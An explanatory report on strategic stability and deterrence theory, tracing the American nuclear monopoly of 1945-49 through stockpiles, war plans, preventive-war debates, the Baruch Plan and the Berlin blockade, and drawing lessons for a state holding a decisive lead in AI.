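# Strategic stability when one state holds a decisive military technology: nuclear precedents and AI

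## Deterrence, stability and what makes a technology decisive

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first, in a crisis or in peacetime. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and each feared a surprise attack by the other. They assumed that each side could badly hurt the other. The idea needs some revision when only one state has a technology that could decide a war, as the United States did with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and as a state well ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) might in future.

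### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, by making the losses and risks of the act outweigh the gains. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, traces the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1961. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the opponent in response, for example by bombing an invader's cities, while deterrence by denial means convincing the opponent that the act would fail, for example because its army could not get past the border.

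Nuclear deterrence is mostly deterrence by punishment, since no state has had a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack. The threat works only if the opponent believes it, and it is hard to make a threat believable when carrying it out would ruin the state that made it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear launch systems, cites French president Charles de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris.

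To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that only the weapons left after an enemy's strike deter it. Many commentators in the 1950s had assumed that two nuclear arsenals would simply cancel out. One journalist had written that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if the ten stood at different bases in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater.

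On Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force faces six hurdles. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, get the decision to retaliate to its crews, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If the hurdles are independent, the chances of clearing them multiply. A weapon with a 90% chance at each of the five wartime hurdles has about a 60% chance of clearing them all, but this falls to about 3% if its chance at each is 50%. An attacker can therefore do a lot of harm to a rival's deterrent without excelling at any one thing. A counterforce strike is an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces or their command system, meant to prevent retaliation. The command system, also called nuclear command and control, consists of the people, sensors,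 computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that the balance between two arsenals is stable only if neither owner could destroy the other's means of retaliation with a first strike. He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man can kill the other but nothing ensures that both will die, so the outcome depends on who draws first. If both men have time to shoot back with a steady hand, neither has a reason to draw first. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 of which only 200 would survive.

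Schelling argued that a missile submarine that nobody can find is reassuring even in enemy hands, because an enemy sure it can retaliate has no need to rush into an attack. He thought a state with no intention of striking first should perhaps not even want a monopoly on such submarines, and he argued this purely on grounds of American self-interest.

### Stability now and stability over time

James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), reports three uses of the term "strategic stability". The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A wider use means no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest means peaceful relations in general. Acton prefers a still narrower definition, in which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear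 that the other is about to. This covers preemption, which is striking from that fear, but leaves out a state that strikes because it expects to win, which is a serious omission once one side is far ahead. Strategic stability, as defined at the outset, covers both motives.

Schelling had modelled the fear itself in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book. Give peace the value 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack the value *h*, suffering one the value −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks for reasons of its own. A state that holds back can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A state that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is the better choice as long as

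*P* < 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate any chance below 50 per cent that the other will attack. Schelling then added *Q*, the probability that an attempted surprise succeeds, and the condition became *P* < 1 − *Qh*. Suppose that winning a war is worth one and a half times as much as peace, so that *h* is 1.5. If surprise works half the time, each side can tolerate any chance of attack below 25 per cent. If better intelligence raises the odds of success to 60 per cent, that limit drops to 10 per cent. If the odds exceed two in three, a state does best to attack even an opponent it trusts completely. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by reducing its own capacity for surprise, provided the other side can see it do so.

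He also found, somewhat against his starting intuition, that with two calculating players, either one of them has enough reason to attack at the outset or neither attacks. Mutual fear does not gradually build into war unless the players are nervous or a warning system makes mistakes. A state that grows more afraid will set its warning system to miss fewer real attacks, which also causes more false alarms that could trigger an attack of its own. Its rival sees the danger rise and usually does the same.

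A balance can pass this test today and still become dangerous later. Acton's companion term, arms race stability, means that no state has reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear force for fear of what an opponent could do by striking first in a crisis. Another danger is preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas preemption answers an attack that a state believes is imminent. The difference between the two is largest when one state has a nuclear monopoly. Its rival cannot launch a nuclear first strike, so the monopolist risks little by waiting another day, and a crisis may look stable by Acton's measure. But if the monopolist waits another five years, the rival may have the weapon too.

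In 1955 a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told President Eisenhower that the United States would soon have a few years as the only power with large numbers of multimegaton weapons, and could then mount a decisive air strike. According to Michael Gerson, writing in the same volume as Acton, the panel expected a stalemate to follow in which each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. The panel called that stalemate a period of instability and urged the government to postpone it as long as possible. Strategists later came to treat the same condition as the hallmark of stability. Acton noted in 2013 that much Chinese writing took balance and symmetry to be part of the meaning of stability, and that some writers concluded the concept could not apply directly between China and a much stronger United States.

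### Monopoly, superiority and decisive advantage

Suppose two states, A and B, are hostile. B has the larger army and could overrun a neighbour allied to A within weeks. Then A builds five bombs, each able to destroy a city. A now has a monopoly, meaning sole possession of a working capability. It can punish B without facing retaliation in kind. But B still has its army. If A destroys five of B's cities, B may overrun the neighbour anyway, and A will have no bombs left to stop it.

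Some years later, A has a hundred bombs and B has ten. A has lost its monopoly but has superiority, meaning that it has more or better weapons of a kind its rival also has. How much A's ten-to-one advantage matters depends on how many of B's bombs would survive a first strike and reach their targets. If A expects two to get through, and would not accept losing two cities in exchange for victory, then B deters A with a tenth as many bombs.

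Suppose A finds a way to locate and destroy all ten of B's weapons, or to shoot down whatever B launches, and can also keep B from rebuilding. A then has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. A has been the leading state and B the trailing state at every stage since the first bomb, but B still had something to bargain with until this last stage.

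The early Cold War shows how far superiority can fall short of this. In 1953, by Gerson's figures, the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 120. Yet Wohlstetter's team at RAND calculated that 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the American B-47 bombers that would move to overseas bases in preparation for war. Schelling's arithmetic shows why numerical leads also lose value as arsenals grow. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of its own. If the state starts with 200, the enemy must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Better weapons can undo this protection in a way that more weapons cannot. If each enemy missile had a nine in ten chance of a kill, the enemy would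 need fewer than 800 missiles, rather than more than 2,400, against the state that starts with 800.

Writers on AI have broadened the idea of decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, use the term for the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" indefinitely. They doubt that AI will deliver it, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level it finds unacceptable, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Most others call the latter a decisive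 strategic advantage, and it goes well beyond a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Writers disagree about whether AI could get a state that far. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could, while Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even very powerful states.

### Dual-use technology

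A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission, for example, is used in power stations and bombs. AI is a more troublesome case because it is general-purpose. A state that builds better AI for medicine or software has also built much of what it needs for many military tasks.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses several military uses of AI, including recognising missile launches, following mobile missile launchers with drones, detecting submarines as they pass sensors in narrow waters, and speeding up command decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues add missile defences, cyberweapons that could cripple a country's infrastructure, and systems that would deceive an enemy about what is happening on the battlefield. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that sensors everywhere, AI to process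 what they collect, and precise conventional weapons could together threaten a rival's mobile nuclear forces without first use of nuclear weapons. Beyond the battlefield, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, expect AI to change the resources behind national power and how well governments understand their own situation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence, their term for AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all later military invention, so nobody could list every use in advance.

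A rival can see some of this development, because interceptors need test flights and drones need factories and airfields. But satellites cannot photograph software that finds submarines in sonar data, or a secret foothold in a rival's network. Hidden advances also misled careful people in the nuclear age. In 1956 the Nobel physicist Patrick Blackett wrote that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. The advance that made one possible was secret at the time, and Wohlstetter observed that it invalidated Blackett's calculations about the safety of bomber bases.

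A rival can also make the opposite mistake and see a military lead in a civilian product. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### The unused monopoly

The United States, the only state ever to hold a nuclear monopoly, did not use the bomb again after August 1945. By the reasoning so far, its monopoly should have been very tempting to exploit, because fear of retaliation in kind restrains nuclear powers facing each other, and a monopolist has no such retaliation to fear.

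There are several possible explanations for this restraint, and anyone thinking about a different technology needs to know which of them caused it. A state that holds back because it has too few bombs will do so only until it has built more. Horror at mass killing might not restrain a state whose weapon kills few people.

One explanation is that using nuclear weapons would have bad consequences for the user. Schwartz and Horowitz, discussing why nuclear threats against non-nuclear states often lack credibility, mention economic sanctions, lost standing, and long-term efforts by other countries to band together against the user. They also describe moral aversion, which may be personal to a leader or more widely shared. Some scholars describe a global taboo on nuclear use, others a weaker "tradition" of non-use. Fear of the consequences and moral aversion might also explain why the United States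 did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, despite its enormous nuclear advantage.

The remaining possible explanations concern military strength. The United States may have had too few bombs in those years to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. Or Soviet conventional forces may have deterred it. They were the stronger ones and Western Europe was within their reach, so the United States could have feared retaliation by tanks and infantry even while it had a nuclear monopoly.

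## The American nuclear monopoly and what it bought

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested its first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. For most of that time the United States had few bombs and few aircraft that could carry them. It never attacked the Soviet Union and got very few concessions from it.

### Bombs, bombers and crews

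According to Department of Energy (1993) figures, the American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to 170 in 1949. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a reference work on American historical statistics, gives higher numbers.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

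The official count is probably the safer one. The same figures for 1946 to 1948 appear in *Realities of War and Strategic Bombing*, a history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command responsible for atomic attack. The book takes them from the historian David Rosenberg's archival work. The 170 bombs of 1949 had a combined yield of about 4.2 megatons, less than half that of the hydrogen device the United States tested in November 1952.

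Strategic Air Command (SAC) also could not launch a nuclear attack at short notice. In early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb. When the Berlin crisis began that March, the only assembly team was in the Pacific, preparing for a series of tests. Assembling the first bomb and delivering it to the bomber unit in New Mexico would have taken about five days, and supplying 20 bombs in 30 days looked doubtful. General George Kenney, who commanded SAC, said he would need at least 200, all delivered at once.

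An ordinary B-29 bomber could not carry the atomic bomb until mechanics rebuilt its bomb bay. The work cost only $32,500 per aircraft, but it was so secret that mechanics waited up to six months for clearance. By March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled the bombs, had approved 124 clearances, with more than 3,200 still waiting. Strategic Air Command (SAC) had 23 modified bombers at the end of its first year and only 35 after another fifteen months, but over 120 by January 1949. A new bomber, the B-45, could not hold the bomb because nobody had been allowed to tell the manufacturer how big it was.

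In January 1948 the Strategic Air Command had six trained atomic crews. To cover staff shortages, its airmen were learning one another's jobs and getting worse at their own. They practised bombing from 15,000 feet, far below the height they would have flown at in combat, because it improved their scores. The aviator Charles Lindbergh flew with them for ten weeks that year and told the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, that their standards were inadequate for an atomic force.

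Few officials knew how small the arsenal was, so the shortage could have made only those few more cautious. James Forrestal did not know while he was navy secretary. President Truman had his first briefing on the stockpile only in September 1946. When General Curtis LeMay asked about it in April 1947, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, replied that he forced himself to forget the numbers.

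### What the war plans expected

In January 1946 American planners proposed dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, which they calculated would cut Soviet aircraft production by 90 per cent and steel production by 36 per cent. The planners had no access to the stockpile figures, and the United States then had nine bombs at most. In Pincher, a plan from later that year, 17 Western divisions faced 113 Soviet ones and another 84 from the Soviet Union's satellites, and the planners expected to lose most of continental Europe.

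In 1948, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a war plan for the first time since World War II. The plan, Halfmoon, called for the atomic offensive to start 15 days into the war. Trojan, an update from early 1949, allotted 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. The first 25 were to be dropped on the ninth day.

Forrestal, by now secretary of defense, wanted to know whether such an offensive would work. A board of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949. It assumed, optimistically, that SAC could fly every mission and deliver every bomb accurately. It estimated that the offensive would kill 2.7 million Soviet people, wound 4 million and temporarily cut industrial production by 30 to 40 per cent, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite losing more than 20 million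 people. The board thought the bombing would make the Soviet people more willing to fight, and that Soviet armies would still overrun most of Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Vandenberg was furious and filed a dissent.

Another study, early in 1950, did not assume that SAC could carry out its attack as planned. It estimated that 70 to 85 per cent of the attacking bombers would hit their targets, that SAC could lose up to half the force, and that supplies would not support an offensive on the scale the planners wanted.

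The fragmentary Soviet evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway finds that Soviet planners in 1950 also expected an American atomic offensive that would fail to defeat them, while their own armies pushed the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. American planners assumed in their December 1949 plan that campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the war. So the monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, and military planners on both sides seem to have known this.

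### The case for preventive war

The argument for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb was that the two countries were likely to remain hostile and the Soviet Union would eventually build one. A war after that would be far more destructive than a war before it, so if war was coming anyway, the United States should fight early. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* sets out this case by comparing an early war fought with rudimentary atomic weapons to a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Bargaining theorists have since made the more general point that a rising state cannot bind itself now to behave well once it is strong. Blackwell's review of Quester's book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, notes that the United States could also have tried to keep its monopoly by threatening war instead of starting one.

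*Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who made this argument. Russell wanted the United States to use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze their cities if they refused. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced postwar planning, but that American leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first.

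The bluntest calls for preventive war came in 1950, when the monopoly was over but the Soviet Union had very few bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the wartime bomb, reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock he would ask why not one. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week if someone gave him the order. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators in a broadcast. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* that similar thinking went well beyond a few outspoken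 officers.

NSC 68, a US government strategy paper from April 1950, gave reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union first. It argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government capitulate and would leave Soviet forces able to dominate most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

Another weakness of preventive war was that it had to destroy the Soviet bomb project to preserve the monopoly, and American intelligence knew little about that project. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) describes analysts who had no direct evidence even of the uranium deposits the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals. Harmon's board expected ordinary industry to recover from the bombing, so the United States would probably have had to occupy the country or bomb it again every few years. The case for preventive war also depended on a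 later war being likely, and none came, although nobody could have known this in 1948.

### Stimson's offer and the Baruch Plan

The other option was to trade the monopoly for something while it lasted. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written nine days after Japan signed its surrender, Stimson (1945) proposed a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would lock up the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one in war unless all three agreed. They would also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy.

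Stimson had earlier wondered whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. He now thought that demanding political reform as a condition of sharing it would only cause resentment. He guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb, but he cared less about the date than about whether the Soviets would be willing partners by then. He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust and speed up the Soviet project. He admitted that under his own proposal the Soviets might get a bomb a little sooner.

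*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* backed Stimson completely. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science adviser, preferred to work through the United Nations in stages. According to the Department of Energy, his plan was for countries to share practical information and set up inspections before anyone renounced atomic weapons. Truman's government took the UN route. It had reason to act soon. A 1946 paper in the State Department records says American preeminence would wane and urges action before other countries had bombs.

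In March 1946 a committee under Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal proposed an international agency to run the dangerous parts of atomic work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN's new atomic energy commission on 14 June. His main change, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, was to demand immediate punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. Baruch was not counting on deterrence, and he told the delegates that the terror of weapons had never stopped people from using them (Baruch, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

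Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons. The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. The United States offered to give up its bombs only after the control system was working, and in the meantime the Soviet Union would have to accept inspection and forgo a bomb of its own. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building bombs. Baruch's manner did not help. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that he seemed to treat the slightest suggested change as an outrage.

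The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan in October 1946 as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Cables discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and Stalin also tried to make their own position look reasonable. In November, after the Americans pointed out that the Soviet proposals did not address international control, Stalin approved adding permanent inspection bodies. At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the report from going any further.

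Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure overdetermined, given the two governments' mistrust and their conflicting interests around the world. Stimson's friendlier offer was never tried, but it is hard to believe it would have stopped the Soviet bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. A better approach might have made relations less bitter, which was most of what Stimson hoped for.

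### Stalin without a bomb

Stalin responded to the monopoly by trying not to look intimidated. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise on the postwar settlement, but the Soviet delegation was stubborn. Stalin called his policy one of "tenacity and steadfastness". He feared any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

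Stalin also strengthened Soviet air defences and reorganised his ground and air forces for large offensives, to prepare for the war he thought the Americans might fight. In Holloway's view, the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. This counts against the expectation that a monopoly produces concessions, because the weaker side had more reason to refuse them.

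Berlin was the hardest test. The city lay inside the Soviet occupation zone, and the Western powers had no formal agreement guaranteeing access by land. In June 1948, after the Western powers announced a new currency for western Germany, the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the city's western sectors. Truman would neither abandon Berlin nor use force, although General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted a more aggressive response. The United States and Britain supplied the western sectors by air.

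In July Truman sent B-29s to Britain as well. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, and their crews thought they were on a training exercise. LeMay, who then commanded American air forces in Europe, said later that the planes "weren't too much good". Truman turned down an Air Force request for custody of the atomic bombs, saying he did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. The first unit that could carry the bomb arrived in July 1949, two months after the blockade ended.

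The American nuclear monopoly did not deter the Berlin blockade. Any argument that it deterred something has to rest on Stalin's restraint afterwards. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes or march into the western half of the city, although they vastly outnumbered the Western armies. Fear of the bomb would explain this, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a major war three years after the last one, and he may have expected to win without fighting. The Joint Chiefs also thought he might, concluding on 19 July 1948 that an airlift could not supply the city for long and that the Western position would become untenable unless the land routes reopened.

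The Berlin airlift moved about 2.5 million tons of cargo and kept the city going until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb probably limited how far Stalin was willing to escalate, but deliveries of coal and food won the dispute. If the bomb emboldened the Americans, it emboldened them only to stay in Berlin. Its effect on American security commitments was clearer. Holloway credits the bomb with giving the United States the confidence to make them, above all the commitment to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

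### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb on 29 August 1949, 20 months later than its government had planned and years earlier than American intelligence expected. In 1946 the CIA's estimates office had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr (2009) notes that the office repeated this estimate in a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

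The analysts had relied too heavily on geology. Prewar surveys showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, so the analysts assumed that a shortage would hold the project back. Yet from early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was reporting shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a material used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States produced three to five tons a year. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that so large a programme was impossible because they believed there was not enough ore. Other forecasts were more accurate. In 1947 the Army Air Forces had said that a Soviet bomb was possible as early as 1949, and Stimson's lower figure of four years was almost exactly right.

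The United States found out about the Soviet test because it had begun looking for fallout. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters, which measured more than 1,000 counts a minute when fewer than 50 was normal. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events. On 9 September the director of the CIA could only tell Truman, in a memo later published by Foreign Policy, that there was abnormal radioactivity in the North Pacific. More flights collected samples, British aircraft found traces north of Scotland, and the US Navy found them in rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Chemists worked out that the debris came from a plutonium bomb.

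Louis Johnson, who had succeeded Forrestal as secretary of defense, still doubted that the Soviets had tested a bomb. A panel that included Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime weapons laboratory, reviewed the evidence and agreed with the chemists. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, partly to pre-empt any boasting from the Kremlin, according to the History News Network. The Soviet leaders had not known that anyone could detect the test, and had wanted to keep it secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own nuclear program.

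The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. Historians disagree about whether even this small arsenal made Stalin bolder. Burr thinks it encouraged him to back North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, and the dates support his view. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. When he explained his decision to the North Korean leader that spring, he pointed out that the Chinese communists could now give Korea more attention.

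### Why the bombs stayed unused

A shortage of bombs explains much of American restraint in 1946 and 1947, when nine or 13 bombs could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union. It explains less each year after that. By 1949 the stockpile exceeded the 133 bombs that the war plan Trojan called for. By 1952 it had reached 841, while the Soviet Union was not yet producing bombs in quantity, and the United States still did not attack. Some of the most ambitious plans also came from people who did not know how few bombs there were, so the shortage could not have restrained them.

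The Soviet army better explains why the United States did not start a preventive war, because that explanation applies to the whole period. Whether they had nine bombs or 170, American planners expected to lose most of continental Europe in a war, at least for a time. A preventive war would have caused the loss that American policy in Europe was supposed to prevent.

War-weariness made this worse. The Army Air Forces shrank from 2.25 million people to about 300,000 in under two years. Of the 218 air groups ready for combat at the end of the war, only two still were by December 1946. Truman held the defence budget to $15 billion when the Joint Chiefs said they needed at least $30 billion. It is hard to imagine the same government starting a war its planners expected to last three years or more.

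Moral aversion is harder to establish. Truman defended the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he did not want to use the bomb again. His reluctance had limits, since in September 1948 he endorsed a policy paper saying that the United States must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly. Eisenhower was more willing to consider using the bomb, and told his advisers in March 1953 that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. That remark is decent evidence that the taboo constrained him. Researchers have since used survey experiments to measure how widely the public shares the taboo.

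The mistaken forecast may have kept the debate over preventive war quiet for a few years, but it does not seem to have decided the outcome. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to hurry, and a correct forecast might have made preventive war a more serious option in 1948. But the forecast was proved wrong in September 1949, when the Soviet Union had barely one bomb and the United States had well over a hundred. If false confidence had been the main restraint, the Americans should have attacked then, or at least begun preparing to. The advocates of preventive war did grow louder, but Truman's government rejected their advice and began a large military build-up once the Korean War broke out.

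### Later one-sided confrontations

If fear for Western Europe was most of the explanation, a nuclear state should be freer to use the bomb, or at least profit from it, against an enemy that cannot threaten anything so valuable. China in 1950 comes close to such an enemy. It had no bomb, and the United States had about 300. Some Chinese leaders feared atomic attack if they entered the Korean War, while others argued that their alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the Americans. China entered the war.

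American officials repeatedly studied using the bomb in Korea and kept finding reasons against it. Chinese and North Korean troops were often too dispersed to make good targets, or so close to UN forces that a bomb might hit both. Attacking bases or cities in China risked a wider war. America's NATO allies were strongly opposed, and Washington worried that using the bomb on Asians again would damage its standing in Asia. Eisenhower later claimed that his nuclear threats had produced the armistice of July 1953, but Holloway, drawing on Russian archives, considers Stalin's death that March the key event.

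Other non-nuclear states have taken similar risks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Political scientists have studied whether such cases are typical, and their results appear to conflict.

In their 2013 article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent change what it is doing or give something up. They analysed more than 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that targets have good reason to doubt a nuclear threat, because a state cannot use nuclear bombs to seize the territory it wants and would seriously harm its own interests by using them as punishment.

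Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published the same year. He compared 52 pairings of states across 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. His reasoning, which *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* quotes to criticise it, is that a strong nuclear force reduces the damage a state can expect from a nuclear war, which lets it run bigger risks in a crisis.

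Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear powers, so they include no monopolies and offer little evidence about 1948. He also counts a state as successful if it achieved its goals in the crisis, even if it only wanted to keep what it had. Keeping what it had is closer to deterrence, and nuclear weapons may well be better at protecting things than at taking them. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only explicit demands, and many of their targets had no nuclear weapons. The difference matters for Berlin, where the United States kept its position in the city, which looks like success, but got no new concession from the Soviet Union.

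Both datasets also miss concessions made before any threat. Suppose a nuclear state wants something from ten weaker states. Seven expect to lose a confrontation and quietly give way, while the other three refuse even after a public threat. A list of public threats would show three failures and no successes, although the nuclear state got its way seven times out of ten. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this problem and their result held up, but no statistical correction can fully recover concessions that left no record. Kroenig's 52 pairings also come from only 20 crises, so they amount to considerably fewer than 52 independent cases, and states with larger arsenals often have other advantages too.

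In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Paul Avey examines why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. He compares Iraq's confrontations with the United States, Egypt's with Israel, China's with the United States in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union's with the United States from 1946 to 1948. He argues that weak states are more willing than strong ones to fight a nuclear opponent. A weak state cannot threaten its opponent's survival, so the opponent would gain little from using nuclear weapons and would still suffer serious political damage. The weak state can reduce the danger further by limiting its war aims. A strong state has to be more careful, because it could threaten its opponent so severely in a conventional war that nuclear use would start to look worthwhile. On this account, the Soviet army's strength made an American attack unattractive, but it was also one reason Stalin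 stopped short of war when he blockaded Berlin.

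## Whether precise weapons are used more readily

Some of American leaders' reasons for not using the atomic bomb depended on how many people it would kill. Those reasons would not apply to a weapon that could achieve as much while killing few people, so the only state with such a weapon might use it much more often.

### What a weapon costs to use

A state has reason to use a weapon when the expected benefit outweighs the expected drawbacks. The expected benefit is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. The drawbacks are the direct harm the weapon does, to the extent that the state cares about it; the risk of retaliation; and political damage, such as sanctions, lost allies and lost votes.

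Suppose a state is considering a cyberattack to sabotage a rival's missile factory. It values success at 10, on an arbitrary scale, and gives the attack a 70 per cent chance of working, so the expected benefit is 7. It puts the drawbacks at 3, which leaves a net benefit of 4, and the attack would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 30 per cent. The state could also destroy the whole city around the factory. That is nearly certain to work and has an expected benefit of 9, but the drawbacks come to 50. The state would not destroy the city even if the factory were five times as valuable.

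Precise weapons can kill fewer bystanders, which gives the victim less to avenge and other governments less to condemn. If the attack is also hard to trace, the victim may not know whom to punish. But reducing the direct harm does not always reduce the risk of retaliation. A missile that kills only a head of state does very little direct harm by the standards of war, but it could still provoke all-out retaliation.

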